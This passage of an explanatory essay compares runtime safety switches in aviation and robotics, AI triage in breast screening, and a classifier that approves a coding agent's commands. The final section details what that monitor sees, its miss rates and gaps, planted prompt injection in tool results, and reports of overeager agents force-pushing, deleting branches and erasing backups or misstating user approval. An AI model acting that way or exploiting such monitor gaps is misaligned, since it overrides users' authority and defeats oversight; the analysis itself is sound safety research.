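2. The baseline controller adds further commands to make a complete plan that begins with the proposed one.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if every state along the way is admissible and would remain so if the machine repeated the last command forever.
4. If the module accepts the plan, it stores the plan and carries out the first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

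For the car, a plan might be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop and stay there. Each accepted plan includes an escape route, so the car always has one that the module has checked. If the machine begins with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one, the machine stays safe even if both controllers fail.

A module that rejected every new plan would satisfy this theorem but be useless. Mehmood and colleagues also prove a theorem about *transparency*, meaning that the module intervenes only when necessary. Under this theorem, the advanced controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the baseline controller always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan. A weak baseline controller therefore can't make the machine unsafe, but it can cause false blocks by failing to find a safe plan that exists.

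In one set of simulations, robots started around a circle and had to swap places across it without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Mehmood and colleagues weakened both controllers by cutting short their calculations. With seven robots, the baseline controller at one point proposed paths that crossed. The module rejected them, and the robots followed the stored plan to safety. With 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans, yet every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

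The other study simulated F-16s flying towards the same point from all around a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks that output turning advice to avoid collisions. The networks compressed a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes and were originally designed for encounters between two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues set a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near collision.

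| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks used directly | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone caused much wider detours. With 15, the aircraft formed a pattern like a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

A margin of half a foot was possible only because the module's predictions came from the same model as the simulated aircraft. With wind or measurement error, the module would have to compute every state the aircraft might reach. This computation took about two milliseconds on a laptop for seven robots with simple motion. The 15 aircraft have 240 state variables and far more complicated equations, and Mehmood and colleagues doubt that an existing tool for such calculations would scale to them.

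Even the plain simulation may be too slow. It ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds. The system chose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. Late checks leave the aircraft following old plans, but they don't make the system unsafe.

### What has to be true of the machine

The proofs remove the need to trust the advanced controller, but they depend on an accurate description of the physical world. The original 1995 design assumed that the system could observe and control the state of the equipment. If a measurement is wrong, the recovery can be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failure in an F-16's navigation system could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors its sensors and shuts itself off if they fail.

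The model of how the machine moves must also be sound. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². A module that assumes 6 m/s² will wait until the obstacle is 79.5 m away, and in the worst case the car will hit it at about 17 m/s (63 km/h), even though the module applied its rule correctly. Engineers can guard against this by assuming a range of braking rates and planning for the lowest, but they have to choose the range before they know every road.

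Finally, the fallback must be safe in every situation where the module might use it. Braking hard is a good response to an obstacle ahead, but not if a lorry is close behind. Choosing a fallback is harder still when two dangers conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace would avoid the ground and then cross the boundary.

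### The cost of caution

Each allowance for uncertainty makes the module switch earlier. If the engineers assumed the road was always wet, the car at 30 m/s would begin emergency braking 118 m from an obstacle, 38 m farther away than a dry road requires. In heavy traffic it might brake this way constantly. The engineers face the same trade-off between misses and false blocks as with a learned arbiter's threshold, but they set it through their assumptions about the machine.

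The module is cautious partly because the full set of recoverable states is too hard to calculate for many complicated machines. Engineers instead use a smaller set that they can prove safe, so the module blocks some commands that would have been harmless. Simulating an escape route during operation, as Auto GCAS and Black-Box Simplex do, can allow a larger set, but the predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

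Some runtime assurance systems adjust the advanced controller's command instead of replacing it, by choosing the closest command that keeps the machine in the safe set. This takes more computation than switching but gives smoother control. A car that could intervene only with full braking would be unpleasant to ride in, and a switch operating near its boundary may flip back and forth quickly enough to wear out parts.

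### When a learned model supplies the state

A navigation system can measure an aircraft's height and speed, and a stored map shows the ground below. No map shows where pedestrians will be, so an autonomous car usually relies on a neural network to find people and obstacles in camera images. A verified decision module in such a car therefore receives part of its state from a trained model that nobody has verified.

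If the network's distance estimates are never wrong by more than 5 m, the module can allow for this error by switching at 84.5 m instead of 79.5 m. Without that allowance, a network that overestimates distances by 10% would delay the switch until the obstacle was actually 72.3 m away, and in the worst case the car would hit it at about 9 m/s. If the network doesn't detect the obstacle at all, no margin helps, because the module has no distance to compare with its limit.

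Nobody can prove such an error limit for every image a camera might record. Developers can estimate one from labelled cases, as with the calibrated thresholds in Pona and colleagues' system, but the safety guarantee then becomes statistical too. At ten decisions a second, a limit that holds 99.9% of the time fails about 36 times an hour on average, although most of those failures will happen when no obstacle is near. The regress returns because someone has to check the network, even though the switch itself needs no further checking.

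In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, published in October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues put this problem at the centre of a research agenda. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those that process language and images.) They point out that if a pedestrian is missing from the system's description of a scene, the later reasoning can be formally correct but not apply to the real scene.

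### Tasks with no recoverable set

Software can sometimes meet the conditions for a verified switch. Sha describes pairing a fast, unverified sorting program with a slow, verified one. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or remove any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting. The output is always correct, whichever program produced it. The component doesn't need a model of motion because it can check the finished answer before anyone uses it.

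Most requests to a coding agent have no such check. Unlike "in order", "a secure payment page that customers will like" has no exact definition, and tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to test. The state is also hard to define, since it may include other companies' servers and what people who read a leaked password do with it. Nobody can calculate which states are recoverable without defining the admissible states and having a way to predict a command's effects.

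A coding agent has an easy fallback, since it can usually just stop, but there is no general test of when it should. In aviation, the hard part is designing the fallback, and physics gives a clear test of when to use it.

Developers can still create a recoverable set for some kinds of damage. If the system keeps a copy of every branch somewhere the agent can't reach, deleting a branch is recoverable, and a simple rule can forbid deletion until the copy exists. The copy must be out of reach because an agent can delete backups too, as happened in the PocketOS case, where the agent erased them along with the database. The gate's code must also be out of reach, because an agent that can edit it has broken Sha's first condition. Copies don't help with sent emails or stolen data, which need a different safeguard.

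### The agenda for foundation models

Zheng and colleagues would let a foundation model control a vehicle or drone only while a Simplex layer confirms that the conditions for doing so still hold, instead of verifying the whole model beforehand. The learned part converts sensor data into an explicit list of objects, positions and relationships, which a monitor compares with verified safety conditions. If a single action would break one of these conditions, the system blocks or changes that action. If the problem is more serious, a verified controller takes over, for example by braking or by holding a drone in a safe hover.

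The learned part would have to provide an uncertainty estimate, the conditions under which its output is valid, and the cases it can't identify. As uncertainty grows, the system would tighten its limits and eventually switch. This is better than passing "no pedestrian" to the monitor as if it were a measurement. But the uncertainty estimate also comes from a trained model or a statistical method, and a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

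Some of the switching thresholds would come from tests near known failures, and Zheng and colleagues write that such thresholds "do not constitute formal guarantees". The system would therefore contain proved conditions, measured thresholds and learned estimates, and Zheng and colleagues leave open how to combine these into one justified safety claim. There is also no general method yet for showing that the list of objects keeps everything from the original scene that matters for safety.

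Often, the conditions to be proved haven't even been stated precisely. An instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the speeds, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers. Zheng and colleagues propose that foundation models draft these specifications and that independent tools and people check them. A tool can detect contradictions in a specification, but it can't always detect that the model left out an exception contained in the original rule.

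Parts of the plan have working precedents. Researchers have verified a small neural controller for emergency braking together with a model of the vehicle, and others have combined a learned navigation policy with fast calculations of where a vehicle could go next. Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that have an exact test of correctness and verifying unrestricted general-purpose models only much later.

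## Breast screening: a score that decides how many radiologists look

Nobody can write an exact test for cancer in code, but a pathologist can later provide a good one by examining biopsy tissue. Breast screening is therefore one of the few fields in which researchers have compared a learned arbiter's decisions with what later happened to the people screened. The arbiter is a risk score that an AI system computes from a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In a Swedish trial, the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

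### Two readers for every mammogram

In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, or in some places if either sees something suspicious, a meeting of radiologists decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. British programmes call this step arbitration, but people carry it out, not a learned arbiter.

Double reading finds more cancers but roughly doubles the work, as Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues note in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). Radiologists are scarce, and almost all the women they check are healthy. In the part of the Swedish trial where two radiologists read every mammogram, they found cancer in about one woman in 200.

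An arbiter could save much of this work by picking out the examinations that need only one reader. A miss would be a cancer that the single reader overlooked but a second reader would have seen. A false block would be an unnecessary second reading, which wastes only a radiologist's time.

### MASAI: one reader or two

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. A commercial system, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10, on a scale calibrated to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Examinations that the software failed to score went through ordinary double reading.

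The trial left only the decision about a second reader to the AI. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, could refer a difficult case to a meeting, and decided whether to recall the woman. But the AI also influenced that radiologist, who could see the score. If the score was 8 or higher, the radiologist could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after a first look. Radiologists had instructions to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

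Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
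| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Removing second readings can't by itself reveal more cancers, so the gain probably came from the scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more alert with high-risk examinations and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. The trial tested this help together with the choice of how many radiologists read each examination, so an arbiter that only chose the number of readers might do worse.

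### Cancers that appear between screenings

A biopsy can show whether a woman has cancer only if she has the biopsy. If the score assigns a woman with cancer to a single radiologist who misses it, that day's records don't show the error. It becomes apparent when she develops symptoms or attends her next screening. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening failed to find it.

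Interval cancers are useful as ground truth because they are identified without the arbiter. The woman sees a doctor about symptoms, a pathologist confirms the diagnosis and a cancer registry records it. Interval cancers also help in interpreting the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. If AI-supported screening finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers in the following two years.

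Some interval cancers are reading errors, while others could not have been seen on the earlier mammogram. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sorted the cases into true negatives, cases with minimal signs, and cases the original readers should have caught. A randomised trial doesn't need to separate these groups, because cancers nobody could have seen should be about equally common in both arms.

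MASAI's final result came in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers against 93. Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, follows from the counts:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

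without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The ratio of the interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours.

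The answer took almost five years from the first screening. The researchers had to follow the last women for two years and allow about six more months for the registry to record every diagnosis. Software changes faster than that. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared version 1.7 of a commercial system, the version number MASAI used, with version 2.1. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers that went to a single reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. For interval cancers, the share given the top score was almost the same, at 45.0% with the older version and 44.5% with the newer one. The update probably made the arbiter better, but MASAI's long-term result comes from the older version.

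### PRAIM: a "normal" label and a safety net

Germany's PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, reported on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. At least one of the two readers used the AI software for 260,739 of them.

The software, from the German company Vara, labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologists' work list. It also had a *safety net* for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the alert. Vara had used earlier German examinations to set the thresholds so that about 60% would be labelled normal and 1.5% would be in the safety net.

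PRAIM delegated less than MASAI did. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, including those labelled "normal", and only people could recall a woman. The label mainly affected how much attention an examination got. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations with the label and 67 seconds on the others.

After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. Recall rates were about equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The safety net showed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were also cancers, because that again takes two to three years of follow-up.

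The adjustment matters a great deal here because radiologists could see the label before choosing which software to use. Some read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and switched to another program for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI software. Before the correction, recalls were clearly more common with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4 without it. Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of evidence from such non-randomised studies as very low, and that of MASAI as moderate.

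Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled "normal". Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But 20 cancers that radiologists found among 154,891 such examinations in the AI group, or 1.3 per 10,000, would have been missed.

That estimate may be too low. In the control group, where radiologists weren't using the AI software, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 "normal" examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000. The numbers are small and the groups differed in other ways, so the label may not explain the difference. But we would expect such a difference if radiologists look less carefully at examinations that software has called normal. Sánchez reviews small or non-randomised studies in which readers did much worse when the AI was wrong. If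 radiologists stopped reading these examinations, the programme would lose its only early evidence about which labels were wrong.

This may soon stop being hypothetical. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a September 2026 press release in which the company Vara said it had received European certification for autonomous AI in breast screening.

### Google's system in the NHS

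In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated Google's AI system in Britain as a possible replacement for the second reader. They tested it first on old mammograms and then on new ones as they came in. Whenever the AI disagreed with the first reader, people would decide whose opinion counted.

The retrospective part covered 115,973 women from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. Kelly and colleagues followed their records for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening. The original screening had found 876 of the 2,001 cancers. Another 336 were interval cancers, and 789 appeared only at the next screening.

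The AI flagged 54.1% of all these cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. Both figures look low because they include cancers that appeared up to three years later, some of which may not have been visible at the time. The AI also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%, so it would have recalled more women (6.5% against 5.5%).

For the prospective part, the researchers connected the system to two London services with 12 screening sites. Between November 2023 and February 2024 it processed 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had set its threshold for each service using historical cases. After about two weeks, they found that its recall rate was far too high compared with the first human reader's.

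| | AI, original threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

In the roughly eight years between the cases used for tuning and the new ones, the services had introduced newer X-ray machines. In the retrospective data, the AI had already recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer model by one manufacturer, compared with 6.3% for an older model. Human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women, especially at the second service, and the mix of cases varied from week to week.

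The AI still ranked cancers above healthy cases about as well as before, scoring 0.98 on the usual measure of ranking quality for both the old and the new cases. Only the threshold was wrong, as it was for the safety probes that Shire and Kim tested after model updates. Kelly and colleagues therefore used the new cases to raise the threshold and didn't change the model. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. The first service met that target, but the second was still 5.3 points above it.

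The recall rate was useful because it was available without waiting for diagnoses. But it measures only how many women the AI would recall, not whether they are the right ones. If a new machine made the AI miss more cancers and raise more false alarms, the two changes could cancel out in the recall rate. The prospective part contained only 73 cancers found at screening. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking the AI's sensitivity to within five percentage points in one group of women takes 150 to 200 such cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

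### When people overrule a correct AI

In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old examinations of 45,602 women and had 22 readers work in pairs to settle the disagreements. With the AI as second reader, the final decisions were about as accurate as with two human readers. People did 46% fewer ordinary readings, but 53% more cases went to a pair.

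Before the pairs met, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers. After the pairs decided, 8.8% were still flagged. For cancers that appeared at the next screening, the share fell from 34.0% to 8.1%. The pairs removed many false alarms, as intended, but they also overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman turned out to have cancer. In 80 of these, the cancer was found only after the original screening.

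Warren and colleagues could check the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of them, the AI had not marked the right place, so a radiologist who looked where it had marked and saw nothing had good reason to dismiss the alarm. In another 24, though, the AI had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else. A human fallback can make a capable model safer but still lose much of its benefit, because people can't always confirm what the model has found.

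### Each programme needs its own threshold

The London services were not unusual. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British regional programme where the AI would have recalled 48.3% of women at the manufacturer's threshold. Calibration on local cases brought this down to 13.0%. Then a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment roughly tripled the rate, although the AI had not changed, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

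Recalibration isn't always practical. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested another commercial system on 10,889 women in Scotland's NHS Grampian region. The vendor recommended recalibrating the system first, but there wasn't time to do this and get it approved. The researchers instead used thresholds from older local cases and paused changes to the X-ray machines during the study. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier local data.

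The AI was still useful. Radiologists took another look at 1,345 examinations that it had flagged and ordinary double reading had cleared. They recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. Follow-up for interval cancers is not yet complete.

De Vries and colleagues also worked out what the same AI would do in 17 arrangements. Used only as an extra reader, it would increase the reading work by 6%. If it was set to its strictest threshold and served as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, it would reduce the work by 44% and miss one cancer that double reading had found. Other arrangements fell in between.

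Ciurescu and colleagues draw the general conclusion in their meta-analysis of 26 studies. They decline to calculate an average workload saving, because the saving is "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology". MASAI shows why. If a share h of examinations goes to two readers and the rest to one, the saving in ordinary readings is

(1 − h) / 2.

In MASAI, 7.2% of examinations scored 10, which gives a calculated saving of 46.4%. Meetings and unscored examinations reduced the actual saving to 44.2%. If scores of 8 and 9 had also gone to two readers, h would have been about 30% and the saving 35%. A programme can choose almost any saving up to 50% in this way, so a large saving is not evidence of a good arbiter. The better measure is how many cancers the programme misses at that setting.

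Ciurescu and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI by keeping a fixed set of local examinations with known outcomes and testing every new version on it before use. They also suggest tracking the distribution of scores, which can reveal a shift within weeks, and retesting after any change to the AI or the X-ray equipment.

### CoDoC: learning the rule itself

In MASAI and PRAIM, people chose the rule for using the score. An earlier system, CoDoC, was designed to learn such a rule from data. It decides whether to accept a diagnostic AI's opinion or leave the case to clinicians. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and the final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

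To judge a new case, CoDoC uses only the diagnostic AI's confidence score, not the image, so it works with commercial products that hospitals can't modify. It learns from the score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis in past cases. For every possible score, it estimates whether following the clinicians would do better than following the AI. A weight sets how much a missed cancer counts compared with a false alarm. CoDoC then produces a range of scores within which the clinicians decide.

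The main difficulty was that the 12,169 British cases used to fit the rule included only 243 cancers, so many different cut-offs fitted the data equally well. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smoothed the estimates across neighbouring scores. On separate cases from the British programme, CoDoC had 25% fewer false positives than double reading, found as many cancers and reduced the clinicians' work by 66%.

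These results all came from historical data, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings hypothetical. In CoDoC's tests on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved results for two of the five commercial products. An arbiter that receives only a model's confidence score cannot identify the model's errors if the score is as high when the model is wrong as when it is right.

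The large screening studies described above all used simpler rules. Research on learned rules continues, for example in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) and *TRUST* (2026), which is about certifying when a mammogram can be dismissed.

### What carries over to other arbiters

Breast screening is an unusually favourable setting for a learned arbiter. Nobody produces a mammogram to get a low score, whereas a coding agent writes the command that its arbiter judges, sometimes after reading text planted by an attacker. Screening cases are also very similar, since almost every woman has the same four images taken and the question is always whether she has cancer. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming exchangeability, which means that future cases resemble the calibration cases, although the London services show that this assumption can fail within a few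 years even in screening.

The repetition also lets researchers count rare errors. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in an event that affects fewer than two in 1,000. An organisation whose agents do many different kinds of work may never collect that many comparable cases.

Most cancers are eventually found, whether or not anyone checks the arbiter. Someone who approves a coding agent's actions often never learns whether the approval was right, because a subtle flaw in a program may never be traced back to it. In breast screening, a pathologist and a cancer registry supply the final answer, so the chain of overseers can end there without proof that the score is sound.

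Some of the methods don't depend on these advantages. A developer can run a new arbiter silently before it controls anything, as Kelly and colleagues did, set its threshold on local cases, and test it again after every update. The developer can also create a fair comparison group by giving a small random share of cases the full check regardless of the arbiter's output. But the check has to produce results much sooner than a cancer registry does, because a developer who updates a model every few months would replace the arbiter several times while waiting for a result like MASAI's.

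## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier that approves an agent's actions

A coding agent can run hundreds of commands in a session, and no registry records which of them did harm. Anthropic's Claude Code originally required users to approve most commands before they ran. In March 2026 Anthropic described *auto mode*, in which a trained classifier takes the user's place. The classifier is the arbiter and the coding agent is the capable model. If the classifier doesn't approve a command, the command usually doesn't run and the agent looks for another way. Auto mode began as a research preview for team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August it became the default on most individual and team plans, after a study in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

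### Approval fatigue

The human check that auto mode replaces was often weak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only one in 100 were dangerous. But users turned down 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them, so they don't approve every kind of request so readily.

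By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

*Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The approval prompts can also be unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, with some reports falling into both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can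 contain anything.

Asking people for approval more often can therefore make them safer only up to a point. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and argues that a guard which requests approval for five actions a day can protect better than one which requests it for 500. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which some experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than other users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works only if the person can react before the harm is done.

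### One deletion, step by step

In the earlier example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent now proposes to delete every remote branch that matches a pattern. In the design that Anthropic published in March, Claude Code first compares this action with an allow-list, which doesn't include it. The list contains tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with rules the user has added. Auto mode suspends any user rule it recognises as broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier.

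Claude Code next checks whether the action only writes or edits a file inside the project folder. Such edits go ahead without review, since the user can inspect and undo them through version control. This is a fixed rule based on recoverability, like the rules in the Simplex architecture, and it keeps routine programming fast. Deleting a remote branch is a shell command, so it goes to the classifier, as do web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

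The classifier is a general language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version, that works from written instructions. It begins with a *fast filter*, which reads a record of the session and answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, it runs without further review. If it blocks the command, the same model rereads the material in a *reasoning stage*, with a new final instruction to think the case through before deciding. The system can reuse most of the computation from the fast filter because almost all of the text is the same.

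Users can edit three parts of the classifier's otherwise fixed instructions: what to trust, what to block, and which exceptions to make. By default it trusts only the repository the agent is working in, and it has more than 20 rules on what to block. In the reasoning stage, the classifier compares the deletion with the block rules, then with the exceptions, and then with what the user authorised. Deleting remote branches matches a block rule because it can't easily be undone. The user asked for a clean-up but never mentioned the remote copies, and under the instructions, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. The classifier therefore blocks the deletion.

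The agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. It might delete only the local copies, or ask the user which ones to remove. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. In an unattended run, the March version ended the program because there was no user to ask.

An agent can also delegate part of its work to a *subagent*, another copy of the model with its own session. In that session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the instruction asks for looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the record still shows that the main agent chose it. It checks again when the subagent returns its results, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning.

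### What the classifier doesn't see

Claude Code shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and their contents. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and everything the tools return.

The explanations could mislead the classifier because the agent under review wrote them. An agent might wrongly state that a branch is its own or that the user approved the deletion earlier. Tool results are risky because they include web pages and files in which an attacker can plant instructions. The classifier rarely needs to read such text to recognise its effect. Anthropic argues that if the agent tries to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, the classifier should block the attempt, whatever prompted it.

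In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when it also saw the explanations and tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the decision. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier lacks information the agent has found. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never gave that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Later rules address similar gaps. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, says that auto mode blocks certain forced deletions whose target is stored in a variable. If the value came only from an earlier command's output, the classifier can't determine what the command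 would delete. The agent can try again with the full path written out. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a command that looks up whether a repository is public similarly doesn't help the classifier on its own, because the answer is in the output, which the classifier doesn't see.

The agent still reads the tool results, so planted text can influence it. A separate probe scans the results first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. The classifier then judges the action that follows. It can still stop an agent that hides a harmful intention in its explanations if the action breaks a rule, but catching a harmful plan made up of innocent-looking actions would need another check, such as monitoring the agent's reasoning.

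### The first evaluation

Anthropic's March evaluation used three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real *overeager* actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of the system. In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic cases |
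|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release actions the fast filter has blocked. It reduced false blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also released about one in nine of the overeager actions the filter had caught.

Most of the evidence about the 52 overeager actions came from Anthropic employees, who either refused an action at the time or flagged the session later. These labels don't depend on the classifier, but they leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The synthetic cases were dangerous by design. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 ordinary calls were harmless. If a few were harmful, some of the blocks counted as false may have been correct.

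Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine misses, which is too few for a precise estimate. At the usual 95% level, a true miss rate p is compatible with nine misses if

| 9/52 − p | ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / 52 ).

The classifier may miss anywhere from 9.4% to 29.7% of overeager actions, or between about one in 11 and nearly one in three. Estimating the rate to within three percentage points would take about 600 such actions, and each requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice. The synthetic set gives a narrower range, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but its cases are invented and cover only one kind of danger.

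Anthropic doesn't say what share of the actions that reach the classifier are dangerous. If it were one in 1,000, then among 10,000 actions the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and falsely block 40 harmless ones, so only about 17% of its blocks would be warranted. The agent usually needs only one retry after a false block.

A count of blocks is also poor evidence that the classifier is useful. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, had included a block since mid-May, and Anthropic presented this in August as a sign that the classifier was useful. But if the classifier judged about 26 actions in each session, a false-block rate of 0.4% would be enough to put at least one block in about 10% of sessions.

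### When approval of one thing passes for approval of another

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes), and the agent tried a *force-push*, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. The classifier treated the request as permission, although the user had not mentioned a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

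This error is hard to test for because the correct answer depends on what the user meant. A pathologist can examine tissue without asking the patient, but often only the user can say whether "clean up" included the remote branches, and they may not have thought about it. A user who reads a permission prompt carefully has an advantage over any classifier because they know what they wanted.

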